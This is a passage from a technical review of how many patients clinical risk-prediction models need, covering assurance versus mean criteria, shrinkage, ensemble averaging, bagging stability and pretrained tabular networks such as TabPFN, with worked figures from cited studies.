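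The mean can mislead when runs split into high and low scorers like this. Suppose 70% of runs score 0.9 and the other 30% score 0.5. The mean is 0.78, although no run scores close to that. If the target is 0.75, the mean criterion is met, but the 80% assurance criterion is not, because it requires 80% of runs to reach the target and only 70% do.

The extra data needed for assurance depends on how quickly failures become rarer. If the two possible scores stay at 0.9 and 0.5, and the failure rate falls in proportion to 1/n, the assurance ratios are:

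| Target | Success rate needed, mean criterion | Success rate needed, 80% assurance | Assurance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 80% | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 80% | 1.9 |
| 0.85 | 87.5% | 80% | 0.6 |

The ratios for the two lower targets are higher than those for the AUC of regressions, which supports the stronger reading of the claim about neural networks. At the 0.85 target, the mean criterion requires more data than the assurance criterion because a few failed runs pull the mean below the target even when more than 80% of runs succeed.

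If the failure rate does not fall as n grows, no sample size will provide 80% assurance. The two versions of RTE suggest that training settings can matter more than the number of cases. A developer can also use validation data to detect a complete failure and then retrain with another seed, so collecting more data may be unnecessarily expensive.

### Seeds and training samples

Experiments that vary only the seed probably underestimate the total variation in true performance, because a different training sample can contain different information and the seed still matters for each sample. Networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that replacing one training case could alter the predictions for about as many test images as changing the seed does.

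Bouthillier and colleagues compared the two sources of variation on five tasks, including image classification, two language tasks and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They trained 200 networks for each source. To vary the data, they trained each network on its own bootstrap sample and tested it on the cases left out of that sample.

Scores varied most when the data changed. The initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. The order of the data and the search for good training settings, which also involves random choices, each had about the same effect as the initial weights.

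Resampling the data changed the test cases as well as the training samples, whereas changing the seed did not change the test cases. The comparison therefore does not show that training samples matter more than seeds for true performance. If a network has an error rate τ and is tested on n random cases, the choice of test cases alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(τ(1 − τ)/n). On the three classification tasks, this formula closely matched the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed when they resampled the data.

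Their result also suggests that the training sample had only a small effect on true accuracy. By a rough calculation for Jordan's CIFAR-10 network, true accuracy would need a standard deviation of about 0.37 points for the effect to change the sample size much. That corresponds to an assurance ratio of 1.12, which large-sample theory gives for a regression with 100 parameters. Choosing 10,000 new test images each time would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, bringing the total to about 0.43 points, nearly twice what the test cases alone would produce. Bouthillier and colleagues saw no such excess on CIFAR-10, although they used a different network.

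This evidence comes from a benchmark with tens of thousands of training images. The performance of a network trained on a few hundred patients could depend much more on which patients the sample included. A direct test would train each network on a new sample with a new seed, then score all the networks on the same test cases. Jordan's formula would remove the test-set noise, leaving the variance in true performance due to the sample and seed together. Repeating this at several sample sizes would give the network's assurance ratio.

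## Experiments that lower variance without adding data

A more direct test than comparing neural networks with regressions is to lower the variance of a single method while keeping the training samples the same size. If high variance raises the required sample size, the lower-variance version should reach the target performance with fewer cases. Comparing networks with regressions cannot show that instability is why a network needs more data, because the two differ in much more than stability.

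The stronger reading of the claim about unstable models predicts a larger proportional fall in required sample size under the assurance criterion than under the mean criterion. If the size falls by the same proportion under both, the assurance ratio does not change, and the experiment supports only the weaker reading. Most methods that lower variance also change bias, so an improvement from one of them can't be attributed to lower variance alone.

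### Shrinking the coefficients

Uniform shrinkage multiplies all the coefficients of an overfitted regression by a factor such as 0.9, which pulls extreme predicted risks towards the average. Pavlou and colleagues estimated this factor for each training sample from 200 bootstrap samples. In their simulated population with 10 predictors, an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 required a sample size of 2,460 without shrinkage and about 2,000 with it.

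That looks like a saving from lower variance, but the slope actually varied more after shrinkage. If a model has a slope of s, multiplying its coefficients by c changes the slope to s/c, so a factor below 1 raises the slope and also stretches its spread. The factor also varies from sample to sample, which adds to the spread. A normal approximation gives the size of each effect at 2,000 cases:

| Method | Average slope | Standard deviation | Chance of an acceptable slope |
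|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.91 | 0.095 | 72% |
| The same ideal factor for every sample | 1.00 | 0.104 | 85% |
| A factor estimated from each sample | about 1 | about 0.117 | about 80% |

The whole gain from shrinkage comes from removing bias in the slope, and the slope's wider spread cancels part of that gain. With 6 predictors, it cancelled nearly all of it. At the sample size that gives a median slope of 0.9, shrinkage raised the chance of acceptable calibration only from 60% to 65%. Pavlou and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the sample size as if shrinkage won't be used, then using it unless the model has very few predictors.

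Shrinkage can increase the assurance ratio. With shrinkage, the median slope was close to 1 at all the sample sizes tested, so requiring an average slope of 0.9 would no longer limit n much. With 10 predictors, an 80% chance of a slope of at least 0.9 would still require about 2,000 cases, which is less than half of the roughly 4,400 needed without shrinkage but far more than the average alone would require. Uniform shrinkage does not affect the AUC.

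Pavlou and colleagues repeated the test on records of 16,679 people who had heart valve surgery in Great Britain and Ireland, 7% of whom died in hospital. For a logistic regression with 11 predictors, their software calculated a required sample size of 2,250 patients for a median slope of 0.9 and 2,740 for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They drew 200 training samples of each size and tested each model on the remaining patients.

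Without shrinkage, the models came close to both targets, even though the software had assumed independent, normally distributed predictors and the real predictors were of mixed types. Uniform shrinkage and two versions of ridge regression brought the calibration slope closer to 1 on average and raised the chance of acceptable calibration, but they also made the slope more variable. The C-statistic improved less. Two samples of 2,740 shared about 16% of their patients on average, so the experiment slightly understates how much independent samples would differ.

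### Averaging several models

Averaging works on the predictions themselves. Suppose K models each make a prediction for the same patient. Each prediction has variance v, and each pair of predictions has correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are K variances of v and K(K − 1) covariances of rv, and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K²:

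Var(average) = [Kv + K(K − 1)rv]/K² = rv + (1 − r)v/K

Averaging K = 10 models with pairwise correlation r = 0.5 reduces the variance from v to 0.5v + 0.05v, or 55% of its original value. Adding more models can remove most of the 0.05v, but none of the 0.5v that comes from the correlation between models.

If the models are networks trained on the same sample with different seeds, r is the share of the variance that comes from the sample. In Lin and Dobriban's example at the peak of double descent, that share was 0.32 out of 1.47, or 22%, so averaging 10 networks would cut the variance to about 30% of its original value. Averaging over seeds barely reduces the variance when nearly all of it comes from the training sample.

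Averaging networks that all use the full sample doesn't change the expected prediction, so for squared error the bias stays the same and any gain comes from lower variance. If the excess error is all variance and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, cutting the variance to 55% of its original value also cuts the sample size needed to meet the mean criterion to 55%. If variance makes up only 40% of the excess error, the same reduction in variance cuts the required sample size to 82%.

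The formula does not show how averaging affects the assurance ratio. If averaging reduces the excess error by the same proportion for every training sample, meeting either criterion takes proportionally less data and the ratio stays the same. The ratio would fall if an occasional bad seed caused much of the spread in performance. In Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, true accuracy hardly varied between seeds, so averaging could raise accuracy but could barely reduce the spread.

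An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, and a small one can also be unreliable. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out that two ensembles of the same size, built the same way, can classify a borderline case differently. The term (1 − r)v/K measures this leftover variation.

### Bagging and its stability guarantee

Bagging trains each model on a random resample of the data, called a bag, and averages the models' predictions. An unusual patient who would distort a model trained on all the data is missing from some of the bags, so that patient has less influence on the average. Bagging can therefore reduce variation due to the training sample as well as to seeds. But all the bags come from one dataset, so they share whatever is unrepresentative about it.

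Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved a guarantee for any method whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. Suppose each bag contains a random share p of the n training cases, and the number of bags is unlimited. Then for any dataset and any new patient, removing one training case changes the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of the training cases, provided that

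δε² ≥ p / [4(n − 1)(1 − p)]

With 500 cases, bags of half the data and δ = 10%, ε is about 0.07, so at most 50 of the 500 cases can shift a patient's risk by more than 7 percentage points when removed. With 50,000 cases, the limit is 0.7 points. Soloff and colleagues constructed a method that comes within a small constant factor of this limit, so no guarantee that covers every method can be much stronger. Their later paper, *Stability via resampling* (2024), extends the guarantee to other outputs, such as sets of weights and probability curves.

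The guarantee weakens quickly when the number of bags is limited. With 500 bags, it allows a further change of about 12 points and lets another 10% of cases exceed the limit. It also covers only typical training cases. If a method memorises its data, removing the one case that matches the new patient can change the bagged prediction by p, or 50 points with half-size bags. Bagging therefore does not provide the uniform stability that McDiarmid's inequality requires.

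The guarantee also does not limit how much predictions vary between independent training samples. It allows each of the n training cases to change a prediction by an amount of order 1/√n. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds variance using the sum of the squares of these changes, which does not shrink as n grows. Soloff and colleagues note that bagging need not reduce variance.

In simulations, bagging greatly stabilised a logistic regression with 200 predictors and 500 cases. With 1,000 cases, the regression was already stable, and bagging made little difference to its stability. Bagging also made a neural network with one hidden layer of 40 units more stable. Without bagging, the network had slightly exceeded the limit that the guarantee sets for bagged models. These experiments measured only the effect of removing a single case, not bias or the sample size needed for a given accuracy.

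A recent experiment compared small and large changes to the data. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, trained classifiers to assign one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives. They had 6,115 deaths for training and used 500 bags of half the data. For one decision tree, they measured how often the predicted cause changed when they altered the training data and refitted the model:

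| Change to the training data | Single tree | Bagged trees |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one death | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Drawing a new bootstrap sample | 31.7% | 12.5% |

Bagging made the tree less stable when one death was missing, because the random choice of bags added noise. It made the tree much more stable when the whole sample changed, which is closer to the kind of change an assurance criterion covers. Under that larger change, bagging made almost no difference to linear discriminant analysis, a simple classifier that was already stable. Both results fit the averaging formula, since averaging can only remove variance that a method has.

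Edelhertz and colleagues also averaged decision trees that all fitted the full dataset nearly equally well. On a set of 7,844 credit applications, 5,497 such trees produced only 347 different sets of predictions. Averaging a selection of these trees still reduced the rate of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%, the same as bagging. On other datasets, both methods usually helped little. Trees that make nearly identical predictions have a correlation close to 1, so averaging more of them barely reduces variance.

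Bagging can also increase bias. A model trained on a bag of half the data is weaker, and a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases. In Edelhertz and colleagues' experiment, a neural network was about as stable with bags of 95% of the data as with bags of 50%, so a developer may be able to avoid most of the added bias by using larger bags.

### Steadier networks on patient data

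The closest test on clinical networks is by Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They used networks with two hidden layers and compared three versions. One was a single network trained in the usual way, and another was the average of 200 networks trained on bootstrap samples. The third was a single network trained with a penalty for predictions that differed from those of the bootstrap networks. The table shows the average distance between each single network's predictions and the median prediction of the bootstrap networks:

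| Dataset | People | Usual network, percentage points | Penalised network, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 4,000 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| GUSTO-I, heart attack | 40,830 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Framingham, heart disease | 4,434 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| SUPPORT, serious illness | 9,103 | 9.2 | 7.1 |

The average of 200 networks was even closer to the median, but the AUC was about the same for all three versions. A developer aiming for a target average AUC would therefore have gained little from the extra stability at these sample sizes. Matijevic and Yau did not measure how much the AUC varied between training samples, so the experiment does not test the assurance criterion.

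The improvement in stability is also less certain than it looks, because the penalty and the averaging both pull predictions towards the bootstrap networks, and the researchers measured success by distance from those networks. They did not check whether two penalised networks trained on independent samples would make more similar predictions than two unpenalised ones.

Part of the improvement may not come from lower variance. If the usual network differed from the bootstrap networks only by chance, about 5% of its predictions should have been significantly far from the median. The figure was 6% in the simulated data but between 55% and 87% in the three clinical datasets. A systematic difference in how the networks trained probably caused the excess, and the penalty would have reduced that difference too.

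Averaging can fail when the sample is so small that some networks train badly. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) tested averages of five networks on eight chemical datasets. Averaging greatly reduced the error on large datasets with smooth relationships, but not on the smallest dataset, which had 272 training molecules. On that dataset, the variation between seeds was larger than the target error. Each network has a fifth of the weight in an average of five, so a single very bad one can make the average inaccurate.

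*Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) describes an ensemble of 16 networks, each with a different part of a small sample held out to decide when to stop training. This may reduce bias as well as variance, because the ensemble as a whole learns from every case, including those a single network would have set aside.

### Learning from other data first

Pretraining makes a model depend less on the new sample by giving it information from elsewhere. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a risk of death whose true value is 10%. The death rate among 100 patients has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the hospital averages that rate with an earlier guess, weighting the two equally, the estimate's standard deviation falls to 1.5 points.

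The guess also introduces bias. If the guess was 14%, the average is off by 2 points and the typical total error is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points, which is still less than the 3 points without the guess. If the guess was 18%, the total error is 4.3 points, which is worse than not using it. With 10,000 patients, the guess has only 1% of the weight and hardly matters.

Tabular foundation models apply this idea to whole prediction problems. Developers train a large network on millions of simulated tables, each with its own relationship between predictors and outcome. A researcher then supplies the training sample and the new patients' characteristics, and the network returns those patients' risks without further training. TabPFN was the first widely used model of this kind.

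A prior-data fitted network keeps the same weights whichever training sample the researcher supplies, so its parameter instability is zero. Its predictions still vary, because the sample is one of its inputs. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) measured this variation by giving 500 simulated samples of each size n to the first TabPFN. The variance of its predictions fell in proportion to 1/n, as it does for an ordinary regression. The bias fell until n was about 1,000 and then levelled off above zero.

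*TabPFN Unleashed* (2025) reports that on two public datasets, updating TabPFN's weights by training it further on the new sample reduced bias but increased variance, especially when the sample was small. Averaging 16 versions of the model lowered variance but sometimes increased bias.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) is the most direct test of whether pretraining reduces the required sample size. It compares three recent models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression designed for small samples. The simulated populations had eight predictors, three event rates and four kinds of relationship between predictors and outcome. A model passed if its calibration slope was between 0.9 and 1.1 and its average predicted risk was close to the truth. Under the study's assurance criterion, the required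 sample size was the smallest of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 at which at least 80% of training samples produced a passing model.

In most settings, neither the regression nor the pretrained networks reached 80% even with 3,000 cases. The table shows the share of samples that passed at that size, with ranges across the four kinds of relationship:

| Patients with the outcome | Regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
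|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Random error in the simulation could explain any differences in the required sample sizes. When Ebrahim doubled the permitted errors, no pretrained network needed a smaller sample than the regression. This is evidence against pretraining greatly reducing the required sample size, though the simulation tested only four sizes and could have missed a moderate reduction.

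The poor results for TabICLv2 come mostly from bias. Its developers divide every log-odds by 0.9 before converting it to a probability, which makes the risks more extreme, and its slope settled near 0.9, at the edge of the accepted range. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1 for outcomes that affected 10% of patients, the share of samples that passed at 3,000 cases rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. The change would alter the slope's standard deviation by only about a tenth. A model can therefore miss an assurance target mainly because of an error it makes with every training sample.

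The pretrained networks did help with the smallest samples. With 200 cases and a 10% event rate, the regression's median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, while TabICLv2's was between 0.83 and 0.85, and the other two networks were generally closer to 1. In data from a large stroke trial, TabPFN-3.5's average calibration error was 2.4 percentage points lower than the regression's with 200 patients, but only 0.05 points lower with 3,000. The slopes show that pretraining reduced bias, so lower variance can't explain all of these gains.

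Other comparisons mainly measure average accuracy. In *When Data Is Scarce*, van Leeuwen and van Erp found that pretrained networks outperformed regression and tree-based methods on samples of fewer than 500 cases. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with twelve other methods on twelve medical tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN was about as accurate as the best of them, including boosted trees, but not consistently better. The difference in sample size may explain part of the disagreement, since prior information matters most when new data are scarce.

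*Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* also reports how much AUC varied across the five folds of its cross-validation. The mean AUC was 0.822 ± 0.053 for TabPFN, 0.787 ± 0.097 for a random forest and 0.728 ± 0.086 for logistic regression. TabPFN had the highest mean and the smallest spread, but each method has only five values, each from a small test set, so differences in spread this large could easily arise by chance.

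A fair comparison of data requirements has to include the pretraining data. A million simulated tables with 100 rows each would contain 100 million cases, compared with the few hundred patients in a small clinical study. Simulated cases take computing time but don't require recruiting anyone, so a hospital may reasonably ignore them when it plans a study. But a regression can use prior information too. In van Leeuwen and van Erp's simulations, pretrained networks were competitive even with correctly specified statistical models that used strong, accurate prior information about their parameters. Comparing a pretrained network with a regression that uses no prior information therefore measures the value of that information together with any advantage of the network itself.
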